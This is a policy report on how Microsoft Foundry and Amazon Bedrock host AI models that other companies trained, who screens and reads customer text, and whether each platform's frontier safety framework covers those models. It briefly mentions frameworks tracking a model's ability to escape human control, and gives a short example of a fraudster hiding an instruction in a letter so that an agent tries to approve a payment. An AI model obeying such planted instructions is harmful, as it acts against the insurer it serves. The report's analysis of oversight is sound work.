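# Microsoft, Amazon and the Safety of AI Models They Host but Did Not Train

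## How cloud platforms sell other companies' models

Microsoft Foundry and Amazon Bedrock are cloud services that give businesses access to artificial intelligence models. Microsoft runs Foundry on Azure, its cloud computing service, and Amazon runs Bedrock as part of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Each company sells some models of its own, such as Microsoft's Phi and MAI models and Amazon's Nova. Between them they also sell models that other companies trained, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, xAI's Grok, Meta's Llama, and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Microsoft counts more than 1,900 models in Foundry's catalogue, the vast majority from outside suppliers. In this report, Foundry and Bedrock are platforms, the companies that trained the models are their developers, and a hosted model is one that a platform offers but did not train.

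Customers can usually buy the same models from the developer, but many prefer the platform because they already have an account there. As InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) explains, a company can spend money it has already promised to Microsoft, log in with the credentials its staff already use, and avoid taking on a new supplier.

### The path of one request

Suppose an insurer builds a tool that summarises claims letters using Claude on Amazon Bedrock. When a clerk presses a button, the tool sends a prompt, made up of the letter and an instruction, to a web address that AWS runs. AWS checks that the insurer's account has permission to use the model. The prompt then goes to servers that hold the model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine how the model behaves. The servers compute an answer, a step called inference, and AWS returns it to the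 tool.

AWS operates every part of this path. AWS's *Data protection* describes a "Model Deployment Account", an isolated area of its cloud that the Bedrock team owns. Each region where Bedrock runs has one such account for each developer's models. After the developer delivers a model, AWS copies the software into the account, which the developer cannot access. Anthropic therefore does not see Bedrock's logs or the insurer's letters.

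AWS also enforces its own rules and the developer's, and may use classifiers to find breaches. These are smaller automated systems that screen prompts or answers and can flag or block them. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, its own staff normally cannot read customers' text either. There are exceptions for apparent child sexual abuse images and for certain recent models. With Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for example, AWS keeps the text for a time and its employees may read what the classifiers flag. AWS's *Data retention* explains that some developers require human review as a condition of access to their models. AWS carries out this review, and the developer never receives the text.

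If the insurer instead uses Foundry and picks a GPT model or Grok, the model falls into a category Microsoft calls "sold directly by Azure", which includes all the OpenAI models on Azure and some from DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, xAI and others. The path looks much like Bedrock's. Microsoft hosts the models on its own servers, filters prompts and answers as they pass, and runs software that looks for patterns of abuse. When that software finds something, it may take a sample of the customer's text for review by other AI models and then, if necessary, by Microsoft employees. For deployments in the European Economic Area, those employees must be located there. OpenAI and the other developers receive none of the customer's text.

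Developers keep some control over customers by contract. Under Microsoft's terms for Grok, xAI can itself enforce its acceptable use policy against anyone who uses the model through Foundry. It is unclear how xAI would learn of a breach, since the prompts stay with Microsoft.

### When the developer runs the model

Claude in Foundry works differently. In the spring of 2026 it was a preview product that customers accessed and paid for through Azure, but the model ran on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* then described the preview as "a commercial integration for billing and access through Azure". In June Microsoft and Anthropic made Claude generally available and added a second option, "Hosted on Azure", in which inference runs on Microsoft's hardware.

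This moved the machines but did not change the operator. Microsoft wrote in its announcement that Anthropic runs the inference, acts as data processor (the company that handles the text on the customer's behalf, with duties under data protection law) and backs the service guarantee. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that Anthropic also remained the seller. So the spring description still holds on the point that matters most for safety, which is that Anthropic's systems screen the insurer's letters and Anthropic's reviewers may look at what those systems flag.

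InfoQ reported in July that flagged text could leave Azure for Anthropic to review, even when customers chose the new option of hosting Claude on Azure. Anthropic's current documentation describes a narrower transfer. Under that option, flagged prompts and answers stay in storage on Azure, and Anthropic's systems receive only data without customer text, such as classifier scores, identifiers and billing records. The other option, "Hosted on Anthropic", remains the only way to get some models through Foundry, including the Claude Fable and Claude Mythos lines. Microsoft told customers in the spring that Anthropic alone would decide who could use Claude Mythos Preview, one of the most restricted of these models, which has strong hacking abilities.

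Buyers care which of the two companies operates a model, mostly because of data protection. InfoQ quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, forbids using Claude through Foundry, while Microsoft can keep the processing of OpenAI's models inside the European Union.

Amazon sells Claude through Bedrock, which Amazon operates, and through the Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* says that Anthropic operates the second service and that data is processed outside the AWS boundary. Customers of that service get new features on the day Anthropic releases them, but give up the isolation of Bedrock. AWS warns them that the product falls outside its compliance programmes and that they are "solely responsible for performing their own due diligence". Who operates a Claude model bought from Amazon, and who is able to read the text, can therefore depend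 on which service the customer chooses.

### Open-weight models and imported weights

Open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's models and Meta's Llama, are ones whose weights anyone may download and run. Microsoft sells some of them directly, as it does Grok. For many others it supplies only the computing infrastructure. Under this option, which Microsoft calls managed compute, the customer rents virtual machines by the hour and runs a copy of the weights on them. Microsoft's content filter, Azure AI Content Safety, is a separate paid service, and the text is not screened unless the customer connects it.

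Another group of models, including Cohere's, falls between these two. Microsoft hosts them, but the developer sets the licence terms and the price. Microsoft applies its filter to the language models in this group by default. Customers can switch it off, and it does not apply to requests that bypass Microsoft's standard interface.

A platform can also have another company run the models. MENA Startup Digest's *Microsoft Makes 26 Fireworks AI Models Available to Startups on Azure Foundry* reports that Fireworks AI runs the inference for 26 open-weight models in Foundry, while Microsoft handles the catalogue, governance and billing. A request to one of those models involves the customer, Microsoft as the platform, Fireworks AI as the operator, and the model's developer, which may not know that the service exists.

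Finally, a customer can bring its own weights. AWS lists several ways to run the DeepSeek-R1 family on its cloud, including a listing in Bedrock's marketplace, Custom Model Import (which loads outside weights into Bedrock) and plain rented servers. An organisation can use AWS controls to block its own staff from using DeepSeek, but these controls do not cover imported weights or weights run directly on a rented server.

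| Arrangement and examples | Who runs the servers | Who holds the weights | Who runs the classifiers | Who can read the text | Who bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-party model: Amazon Nova, Microsoft's MAI models | Platform | Platform | Platform | Platform, within its own rules | Platform |
| Hosted model that the platform operates: Claude on Bedrock; GPT and Grok on Foundry | Platform | Platform has a copy | Platform | Platform, within limits that vary by model; not the developer | Platform |
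| Partner's model on the platform's servers: Cohere on Foundry | Platform | Platform has a copy | Platform by default; customer can turn the filter off | Platform, as data processor | Platform's marketplace, at the developer's price |
| Hosted model that the developer operates: Claude in Foundry; Claude Platform on AWS | Developer, in some cases on the platform's hardware | Developer | Developer | Developer | Platform |
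| Open-weight model on rented machines: Foundry managed compute | Customer, on the platform's machines | Anyone; the customer deploys a copy | Customer, if it connects any | Customer | Platform, by machine time |
| Weights that the customer imports: Bedrock Custom Model Import | Platform | Customer supplies them | Platform may run its general abuse detection; customer adds the rest | Customer; platform in rare cases | Platform |

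Microsoft or Amazon usually sends the invoice, whichever company operates the model, so the last column hardly varies. Being billed by one of them is a large part of these products' appeal, and also why a customer may assume that Microsoft or Amazon has checked what it sells.

### Shared responsibility

Cloud companies divide duties with their customers under an established arrangement they call shared responsibility. In AWS's version, AWS protects the infrastructure that runs its cloud, and the customer looks after its own content and configures the services securely. AWS is therefore at fault if a thief steals a disk from a data centre, and the customer is at fault if it leaves a database open to the internet. The rule works because each party is responsible for the layer it controls, which the other cannot easily access.

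A hosted model fits neither layer well. The insurer cannot inspect or correct Claude's weights. AWS holds a copy of them but did not choose the training data or decide which requests the model should refuse. Anthropic did both, but on Bedrock it cannot see what customers do with the model. If the model gives dangerous advice, Anthropic could retrain it, AWS could cut off the user, and the insurer knows what the tool is for.

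Conventional cloud security addresses only part of the problem. Microsoft has told customers that models are "just software, running in Azure Virtual Machines", and that it already protects Azure against hostile software in such machines. That is a good answer to the worry that a model might attack Microsoft's servers, but it doesn't address the worry that a model might help a customer attack somebody else. In that case the harmful answer leaves the machine as ordinary text, which is how the service is designed to work.

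The platforms' general terms place much of the responsibility on the customer. AWS makes Bedrock customers responsible for what they and their users put into a model and for what it produces. Microsoft's customers must choose a suitable model, read the developer's documentation, and take measures to keep their use within the rules. These duties are sensible for a customer such as an insurer using a model to summarise letters, but they do little to prevent harm when the customer intends it.

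Adding the developer to the usual arrangement of one provider and one customer also makes it harder to tell which terms apply, even for fairly simple questions. In April 2026 Meyer (2026), in *Clarification Need*, asked on Microsoft's question forum what Anthropic keeps of the text that passes through Claude in Foundry, and under whose rules. A moderator from Microsoft's external staff replied that this was a "shared-responsibility model between Microsoft and Anthropic", and that Anthropic's terms, Microsoft's terms and a commercial agreement between the two companies all applied. The moderator added that some provisions of that agreement might not be public and that no single document covered everything. Anthropic has since explained much more about storage.

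### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Shared responsibility developed around data breaches and broken servers. AI companies have published separate policies, called safety frameworks, for finding and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards or stop. Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, using a classifier, limiting who gets access, and monitoring use.

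Microsoft's framework grades a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as low, medium, high or critical. A model is graded medium if it gives an expert with a doctorate some help in developing a known weapon, and high if it meaningfully helps a person with an ordinary science education to develop and deliver one. If a model is graded high, Microsoft must decide what protection it needs before release. Amazon's framework has a single level in each area, the "Critical Capability Threshold", at which the team developing an Amazon model applies safeguards.

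Sixteen companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, voluntarily promised to publish frontier AI safety policies when they accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy. Eight of these policies, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, contained both capability thresholds and conditions for halting a model's deployment. METR also found conditions for halting development in Microsoft's policy, but not in Amazon's.

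All this is easiest to apply when one company trains a model, tests it, sells it and watches how people use it. Hosting splits those jobs between companies, so the central question is who must make sure that a hosted model is safe to sell. One view leaves the duty with the developer, which knows the model best and can change it. A second gives the platform duties of its own, since it chooses what to list, profits from the sale and often runs the servers. A third holds that the platform should act for governments, enforcing public rules on developers and customers who might otherwise ignore them. No single view fits every arrangement in the table. Leaving the duty with Anthropic is at least workable for Claude in Foundry, where Anthropic screens the traffic itself. It is much harder to see how DeepSeek could carry out the same duty for a copy of its weights on a machine that a stranger has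 rented from Amazon.

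## What Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks cover

Microsoft and Amazon each wrote a safety framework with their own models in mind. Amazon explicitly limits its promises to those models. The scope of Microsoft's framework is less clear. Some phrases suggest that it covers hosted models and others suggest that it doesn't, but it does cover a few models that other companies trained.

### Microsoft's risk levels and its promise to pause

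Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, commits the company to watching for five dangerous abilities in AI models: helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping with destructive cyberattacks, doing expert work on their own (including AI research), escaping human control, and manipulating people on a large scale.

Testing has two stages. Microsoft first screens a model with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, in general skills such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. The idea is that a model needs these skills before it can be dangerous in the more specialised ways. Microsoft prefers benchmarks on which the best models still score below about 70%, since an easier test would no longer separate strong models from the strongest. If a model performs at the frontier, Microsoft moves to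 a deeper assessment, in which testers try to draw out the dangerous ability itself. They may fine-tune the model for the task or connect it to tools, and they sometimes bring in outside evaluators. Microsoft then gives the model one of its four grades for each ability. For cyberattacks and autonomous work, the grades mean roughly this:

| Level | Cyberattacks | Autonomous work |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Gathers public information about threats but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Completes a few basic tasks, such as software jobs that take a person under an hour |
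| Medium | Helps an unskilled person with simple phishing and similar attacks by automating parts of the work | Completes software tasks worth a few hours of human work, but needs help when something complex goes wrong |
| High | Meaningfully helps someone of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks, for example by finding chains of unknown flaws | Completes varied tasks worth several days of human work and recovers from complex errors, or does most coding at expert level |
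| Critical | Meaningfully helps an unskilled person find and exploit major flaws, or lets a well-funded expert attack hardened targets in new ways | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human staff |

A model reaches the critical level for weapons if it meaningfully helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes it much easier for an unskilled person to build and use a known one. Microsoft has not yet set levels for loss of control or manipulation, and says it is still researching how to test for these risks.

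Microsoft can release a model graded low or medium risk under its ordinary responsible AI rules. A model graded high or critical needs further review and more safeguards, after which Microsoft tests it again. Executives may approve it only if the safeguards have lowered its grade to medium or below and they accept a written case that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk. If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot reduce far enough, it promises to "pause development and deployment" until it can.

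Microsoft made the same promise in 2025 and has not made it depend on what competitors do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, and some now cite what their competitors do. On paper, then, Microsoft holds its own models to a stricter promise than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta make for theirs, which Microsoft also sells. An obvious weakness of the promise is that Microsoft itself decides when a risk is too great to manage. The promise also helps a Foundry customer only if the framework covers the model the customer uses.

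### Which models Microsoft's framework covers

Microsoft states its framework's scope most plainly in an appendix, in short passages on loss of control and manipulation, where it writes that the framework "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft". In the main text, it describes which models it will test differently. It promises to screen "any model that is in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws", and gives as examples the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. It also promises to screen models that it substantially fine-tunes itself, including third-party ones.

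Taken literally, "any model" would include much of what Foundry sells. The most capable GPT and Claude models fall under at least some of these laws, which exist to regulate models of that kind. Microsoft could run the general benchmarks on such a model before listing it, even one it did not train, and elsewhere in the framework it mentions the wide range of models it develops, uses and deploys. If this reading were right, Microsoft would have promised to assess every leading hosted model in addition to the developer's own assessment, and to stop selling any it could not make safe.

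The rest of the text makes this hard to believe. Microsoft promises to run the screen during and after pre-training (the first and usually longest phase of training), after later rounds of training, and before deployment. It cannot follow that schedule with a Claude model, which Anthropic trains and delivers finished. The deeper assessment may involve fine-tuning the model to bring out its most dangerous abilities, which Microsoft cannot freely do with a model that Anthropic runs. Even the security rules are written as if Microsoft operates the machines on which "its models" are trained.

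The reference to laws also favours a narrower meaning. California's law, *SB 53*, requires a large frontier developer to write and publish a framework for its own frontier models, so it covers GPT models as OpenAI's responsibility. Microsoft's phrase therefore more naturally means the models for which the law makes Microsoft responsible than every model the law covers.

The rule on fine-tuning, which brings in third-party models that Microsoft retrains, makes better sense as an exception to a general limit. If every leading third-party model already had to pass the screen before Microsoft sold it, and again every six months, Microsoft would have had much less need for the rule.

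In both passages, the words about first-party development grammatically describe the whole framework. This counts against reading the "first party" limit as applying only to loss of control and manipulation, with hosted models still covered for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy.

The text therefore best supports reading Microsoft's framework as covering the frontier models Microsoft develops and other companies' models that Microsoft has heavily retrained. Some doubt remains because Microsoft could have written "any Microsoft model" but did not. Microsoft could settle the question by adding a sentence on hosted models.

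### What changed from the 2025 version

The earlier version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), gives a little more support to the idea that hosted models once fell within the framework. Microsoft promised to screen any model that its teams were "optimizing for frontier capabilities" or that it otherwise expected to have them. It defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the best existing models in one general skill, or better performance than those models in most general skills. It also promised to screen any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. Neither test depended on who had trained the model, and Microsoft had good reason to expect frontier capabilities from OpenAI's next flagship. But the 2025 version also placed the first screen during pre-training, which already made it difficult to apply to someone else's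 model.

In 2026 Microsoft replaced both tests with the reference to laws. In its change log, Microsoft describes this as aligning the framework's scope with that of regulations, after the EU completed its code of practice for general-purpose AI and California and New York passed their laws. The change gives Microsoft less discretion over which models count. The looser wording could have been read to cover hosted models, but the new wording probably can't, since these laws concern developers.

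In 2025 Microsoft promised to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months. It now does so when something material changes the risk of a deployed model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. The general screen still recurs every six months. Microsoft added loss of control and manipulation to its framework in 2026.

### The one-third rule

Fine-tuning a model can add abilities that its developer never tested, so Microsoft set a threshold for when it should treat a fine-tuned third-party model as its own concern. Fine-tuning by Microsoft counts as substantial when it uses more than one third of the computing operations that went into the model before that fine-tuning.

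Suppose another company used 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model. Microsoft would have to screen its own version if it used more than a third as many, or 2 × 10^25, for further training. AI companies often keep their training computation secret. When Microsoft does not know the figure for a third-party frontier model, it uses a default threshold of one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

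The default can be stricter than the rule it replaces. If the developer in this example had kept secret how much computation it used to train the model, Microsoft would reach the default after using about one eighteenth of that amount, and would have to screen the model much sooner.

Even so, ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. On that estimate, fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 operations, and Microsoft would need more than 5,000 times as many to reach its default threshold. The rule will therefore cover projects in which Microsoft continues training another company's model on a large scale. It does not apply to fine-tuning by customers, and it measures only the amount of further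 training, which is a poor guide to whether that training weakened a model's safeguards.

### Amazon's three thresholds

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, published in February 2025, sets thresholds in three areas. A model crosses the weapons threshold if its expert-level, interactive instruction would let someone without specialist knowledge reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It crosses the cyber threshold if it gives a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, material help in finding valuable new flaws and automating attacks on them. For both, Amazon counts only help beyond what public research and existing tools such as internet search provide. A model crosses the third threshold if it can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that would pose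 severe risks.

This last threshold is close to Microsoft's critical level for autonomy. Amazon has no equivalent to Microsoft's high level, which a model can reach by doing several days' worth of varied work without help. A model with that ability could need extra safeguards under Microsoft's framework well before it needed any under Amazon's.

Amazon first runs what it calls a maximal capability evaluation to find the limit of what a model can do. The evaluation combines benchmarks, attempts by experts to provoke dangerous behaviour, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. If the model crosses a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards and tests whether they work. It promises not to deploy the model until they do, but does not promise to stop developing it.

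All of these commitments concern Amazon's own models. At the start of the framework, Amazon promises not to deploy frontier models "developed by Amazon" that exceed the thresholds without appropriate safeguards. It uses the same words to define which models must be evaluated before release. The internal procedure also assumes that Amazon built the model, because the team that built it applies the safeguards, and any result above a threshold goes to the senior vice president in charge of that team, the chief security officer and the lawyers. No team at Amazon built Claude, so under this procedure no team would be responsible for applying safeguards to it.

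Some parts of Amazon's framework are relevant to hosted models. Amazon describes AWS teams that detect and block abusive customers, and promises to share information about threats with other model providers. But these passages describe how AWS protects its cloud in general, and Amazon does not make these measures a condition for selling another company's model.

Amazon confirmed the narrow scope in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure published that October. It described itself as both a developer and a deployer of AI, but said the report focused on its Nova models. It also described the framework as its way of classifying risks in Nova. By then Amazon had applied the framework to Nova Premier, its most capable model. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna (2025) reported for Amazon that the model was safe for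 public release. Amazon had also hired outside evaluators, including Nemesys Insights for weapons and METR for automated AI research. This was serious work, but Nova Premier competes on Bedrock with other models that Amazon has not promised to test in this way.

Amazon does not appear to have replaced its February 2025 framework, although California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, as National Law Review noted. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the law requires a large frontier developer to review its framework annually but to update it only if necessary. Amazon had already promised to revisit its own at least once a year, which it could do without changing the text. Still, the framework is old by the standards of this field, and Microsoft revised its own within a year.

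When Reuters asked Amazon in September 2026 about calls to slow AI development, the company said models should be released when they are ready and safe, after rigorous testing. The Reuters story, published in The Straits Times as *Amazon enters AI safety fray, calls for "rigorous testing," safeguards*, mentions no new framework and does not make clear whether Amazon meant that standard to apply to models that other companies release through Bedrock.

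The set of models that Amazon's framework covers may be shrinking. In July, eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) cited a Business Insider report that Amazon was scaling back several Nova models, including Premier, to concentrate on a new frontier model. The framework would cover that model too, but for now many of the strongest models on Bedrock come from companies whose models it does not cover.

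### What governs hosted models instead

Microsoft has a wider responsible AI programme, which it says covers all the models and systems it develops and deploys. Hosted models fall within it. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft's 2025 Responsible AI Report Shows Deeper Governance and Global Reach*, a summary of Microsoft's transparency report for that year, describes tighter risk checks before every major model is deployed, especially models in the Azure OpenAI service and Microsoft's own Phi models. OpenAI trained the models in the Azure OpenAI service, so Microsoft was reviewing at least some models it had not made. This does not show that Microsoft graded those models on the framework's scale, or that a high grade would have stopped their release.

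Microsoft rebuilt the programme's rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, in 2026. *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026) explains that the Standard now has separate requirements for models, platform services and applications, which also vary according to whether Microsoft built a system or only deploys it. This gives Microsoft a place to set out its duties as a distributor of hosted models. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* also describes a central process for checking, before release, that teams have dealt with the risks. A customer choosing between Grok and a Microsoft model would benefit from knowing whether that process includes tests for weapons and hacking abilities when another company trained the model. Microsoft also runs security scans on prominent hosted models, but VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility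 AI models for malware* describes these as checks for software defects (malware, backdoors and tampering), not for such abilities.

AWS relies more on rules for customers. Its responsible AI policy forbids uses such as harming children, spreading deliberate disinformation and getting around a model's safety filters. Its service terms cover privacy and the customer responsibilities described earlier. These rules apply to Claude as much as to Nova, so they cover more models than the framework does. But they restrict what customers may do, and set no level of ability at which AWS would refuse to sell a model.

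Amazon examines other companies' models when choosing which ones to use to defend its own systems, and weighs speed and cost as well as effectiveness. Stephen Schmidt, its chief security officer, said in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) that "we look at each major model and release in depth". Such an examination could reveal dangerous abilities, but Schmidt did not present it as a test that a model must pass before customers can buy it.

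If Microsoft or Amazon had trained Anthropic's Mythos models, that company's framework would very probably have required extra safeguards and a second round of tests before release. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. These abilities closely resemble Microsoft's example of a high cyber risk and come near Amazon's cyber threshold.

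When Amazon added Claude Fable 5.2 to Bedrock in November 2026, the related Mythos 5.2 was available only through Anthropic's verification programmes. Observer reported that the two products share an underlying model but give customers different capabilities. As the model's developer, Anthropic decided what most Bedrock customers could buy and what only verified users could have.

This arrangement works only if the developer has its own framework and follows it. The Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek had published none and gave it an F for that part of the index, but both platforms offer its models. These models may all fall below Microsoft's high level and Amazon's thresholds, in which case the missing safeguards would matter less. But someone has to test them to find out, and neither Microsoft nor Amazon has promised in its framework to do so.

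## The case for leaving safety duties with the developer

A platform could argue that the company that trained a model should be the one to test it for dangerous abilities. The developer knows what went into the model, can study it with its safeguards removed, and can retrain it if something is wrong. It also sells the model through several channels and can compare what happens on each. If the developer alone has this duty, platforms need not repeat its tests and the public knows whom to hold to account. The platform would keep its servers secure, as cloud companies have always done, and the customer would decide what the model may do inside the customer's own systems.

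Neither Microsoft nor Amazon has published this argument in full. Amazon comes closer, in its executives' public remarks and its customer contracts.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported a more measured approach. Four days later, an Amazon spokesman made the call for rigorous testing described earlier. Infobae's *Amazon pide que los modelos de IA lleguen al público* (2026) named him as Tom Parnell. According to The Straits Times, Amazon did not call for a slowdown or say whether it would work with the other companies on safety.

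Reuters understood Amazon to be addressing AI labs, which would leave the testing to developers. But a Claude model reaches the public both when Anthropic releases it and when Amazon lists it on Bedrock, so Amazon could also have to check it under the same standard. The chief executives of Nvidia and Meta had argued more bluntly the day before that individual companies must assess and control AI's risks.

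### Knowledge of the model

The most persuasive argument is that the developer is better placed to test what a model can do. A finished model will usually refuse to help someone make a nerve agent, and a tester who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether the model is capable of helping. This matters because someone may later find a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. The developer can check for the capability by testing a version that it has not trained to refuse. It also knows whether it removed dangerous material from the training data.

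AWS already relies heavily on developers for safety. It tells customers in *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications* that the models in Bedrock are "inherently designed with safety mechanisms to prevent harmful outputs". When AWS hosts a model it did not train, the developer built those mechanisms.

An outside evaluator can check the developer's work once on behalf of every platform, and Amazon hired evaluators in this way for its own Nova Premier. A critic might still want the developer to give the platform the unrestricted model, or at least its test results, because a second team might catch something the first missed or preferred not to see. But every extra copy of an unrestricted model is another that thieves could steal. Relying on outside evaluators seems a good answer when the developer runs serious tests and lets somebody check them, but it offers little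 reassurance about DeepSeek, which has published no safety framework.

### The power to correct it

If a flaw appears after release, the developer can retrain the model and send the corrected version to every platform. AWS can filter Claude's answers or stop selling the model, but AWS cannot fix the model itself.

Open-weight models are an exception. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists the seller of each model that customers can use on Bedrock without renting servers. Anthropic, Cohere and AI21 Labs sell their own models. AWS sells Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and for most Qwen models the additional terms are the public licence that accompanies the weights. Alibaba can publish better weights, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded, and AWS decides which version Bedrock customers get.

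Supporters of leaving the duty with the developer can argue that it applies before publication, and that Alibaba should test all the more carefully because it cannot take the weights back. This is reasonable, but it leaves nobody responsible for flaws discovered later. Alternatively, a company that sells access to a model with public weights could take over the developer's duty. One company would still be accountable, but for Qwen on Bedrock it would be Amazon, whose framework covers only models that Amazon developed.

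### Limits around the model

On 23 November 2026 Matt Garman, chief executive of AWS, published a blog post arguing that safety comes mainly from the engineering around a model. Hindustan Times quoted him as saying that companies earn trust by building systems in which "outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them". He compared this to a car, in which the driver relies on the steering and ordinary brakes and keeps the emergency brake as a last resort. He was writing largely about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. An agent, he wrote, should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer.

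Suppose the insurer from the earlier example gives its clerk an agent. The clerk can read claims but cannot approve payments, so neither can the agent. If the model misreads a letter, or a fraudster hides an instruction in one, the payment system still rejects the agent's request to approve a payment. AWS does not need to know why the model went wrong. The insurer, which knows what the clerk's job requires, sets the limits. About a week after the post, Garman announced new products for this purpose at AWS's annual conference. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) describes one that gives every agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials.

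The approach suits a company that sells many models it did not train, and it is sound security practice. It also helps AWS's business, because customers who feel in control will buy more. Moore (2026) reported in *'Get the foundation right'* that Garman urged companies to be bold in deploying AI.

But permissions limit only what a model can do in the customer's systems, so they do little to stop a customer who intends harm. Someone who wants advice on building a weapon needs only a written answer, which the model can give without special permission. Garman's claim is convincing for accidents and misbehaving agents, but much less so for deliberate misuse. His supporters could reply that refusal training and classifiers deal with misuse, and that developers are best placed to supply them. Garman himself called on developers to stress-test the controls on their models. On this reading, permissions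 supplement the developer's duty without making it less important.

The customer's share of the work is also larger than the comparison with a car suggests. AWS has told organisations to use their own access policies to control which Bedrock models their staff can use. A large company may also run agents on several clouds. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that she didn't think the industry had fully solved how to govern them together. She added that customers who get their infrastructure and security controls from one provider still need ways to test whether the controls work.

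### Sight of its use

Garman also said that labs should continuously monitor their models, which is difficult on his own platform. If Anthropic closed a hacking group's account, the group could move to Claude on Bedrock. Anthropic could recognise the group's methods from its prompts, but AWS does not share those prompts with Anthropic. AWS reserves the right to tell a developer about a customer's use of the developer's model, as long as it leaves out the customer's content. Under Cohere's terms for models sold through cloud marketplaces, Cohere receives usage data, including volume, but no customer data unless the customer asks it for support.

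The developer has other ways to find out how customers use its model. Anthropic's terms for Bedrock require customers to answer reasonable requests for information about who they are and how they use Claude, and Anthropic may suspend their access if it reasonably believes they have broken its rules. If a model is especially dangerous, its developer can refuse to sell it through any service it cannot monitor. A developer can also run the service itself, as Anthropic does with the Claude Platform on AWS.

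All this gives a determined developer a fair amount of control. On Bedrock, though, the developer still depends on AWS to spot suspicious customers, and AWS tells customers in its terms only that it "may" run automated checks. Some developers insist on human review, but AWS carries it out.

### One accountable company

Leaving the duty with one company should prevent wasted effort. If Microsoft and Amazon each repeated Anthropic's weapons tests on the same Claude model, they would probably learn little that Anthropic didn't know, and they would have less time for models that nobody had tested. Giving one company the duty should also prevent gaps, because that company could not assume that another had done the work.

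The contracts do not make the developer accountable in this way, at least for most kinds of harm. AWS classes Claude on Bedrock as "Third-Party Content", which its general agreement lets customers use at their own choice. By using the model, the insurer accepts Anthropic's terms. According to *Bedrock third-party model terms apply*, a record from the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, AWS still had this clause in the version dated 1 October 2026. Anthropic's terms require the insurer to follow its usage policy and to judge whether the model's answers suit their purpose.

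AWS adds its own duties through its Responsible AI Policy, which makes customers and their users responsible for all decisions they make and advice they give based on its AI services. Customers who use a model for serious decisions, such as those about medical care or credit, must assess the risks and arrange human oversight. They must also comply with laws on AI, including the EU AI Act.

Some customers pass the terms on to their own customers. Hyland, a software company, refers buyers of its products to both AWS's terms and the model developers' terms in its *Additional AI Terms* (2026). The rights and duties of a firm that buys such software may therefore depend on two companies it has never dealt with.

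Intellectual property is an exception. AWS promises to defend customers against claims that the output of its own Nova models infringes someone's intellectual property, and to pay any final judgment or settlement. It makes no such promise for Claude on Bedrock, but Anthropic does. The company that trained the model therefore generally pays for this kind of claim.

For other harms, Anthropic supplies Claude "as is", without a warranty that it is fit for any particular purpose. Apart from its promises to defend customers, it limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The customer must defend Anthropic against claims that result from breaches of the usage policy. Defenders of the developer's duty can reply that these clauses only divide losses between businesses, and that a developer's duty to the public comes from its safety framework and the law. That is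 a fair distinction, but it also means that the contracts don't prove that developers have accepted the duty.

The contracts and procedures also leave some gaps. When AWS suspects that someone is abusing the insurer's tool, it may send the insurer a report with a small sample of identifiers for the suspicious prompts. It expects the insurer to acknowledge the report within 24 hours and investigate. But AWS leaves Bedrock logging off by default, so an insurer that has never turned it on may have no record of what those prompts contained. Anthropic can't supply the text either, because it never received the prompts.

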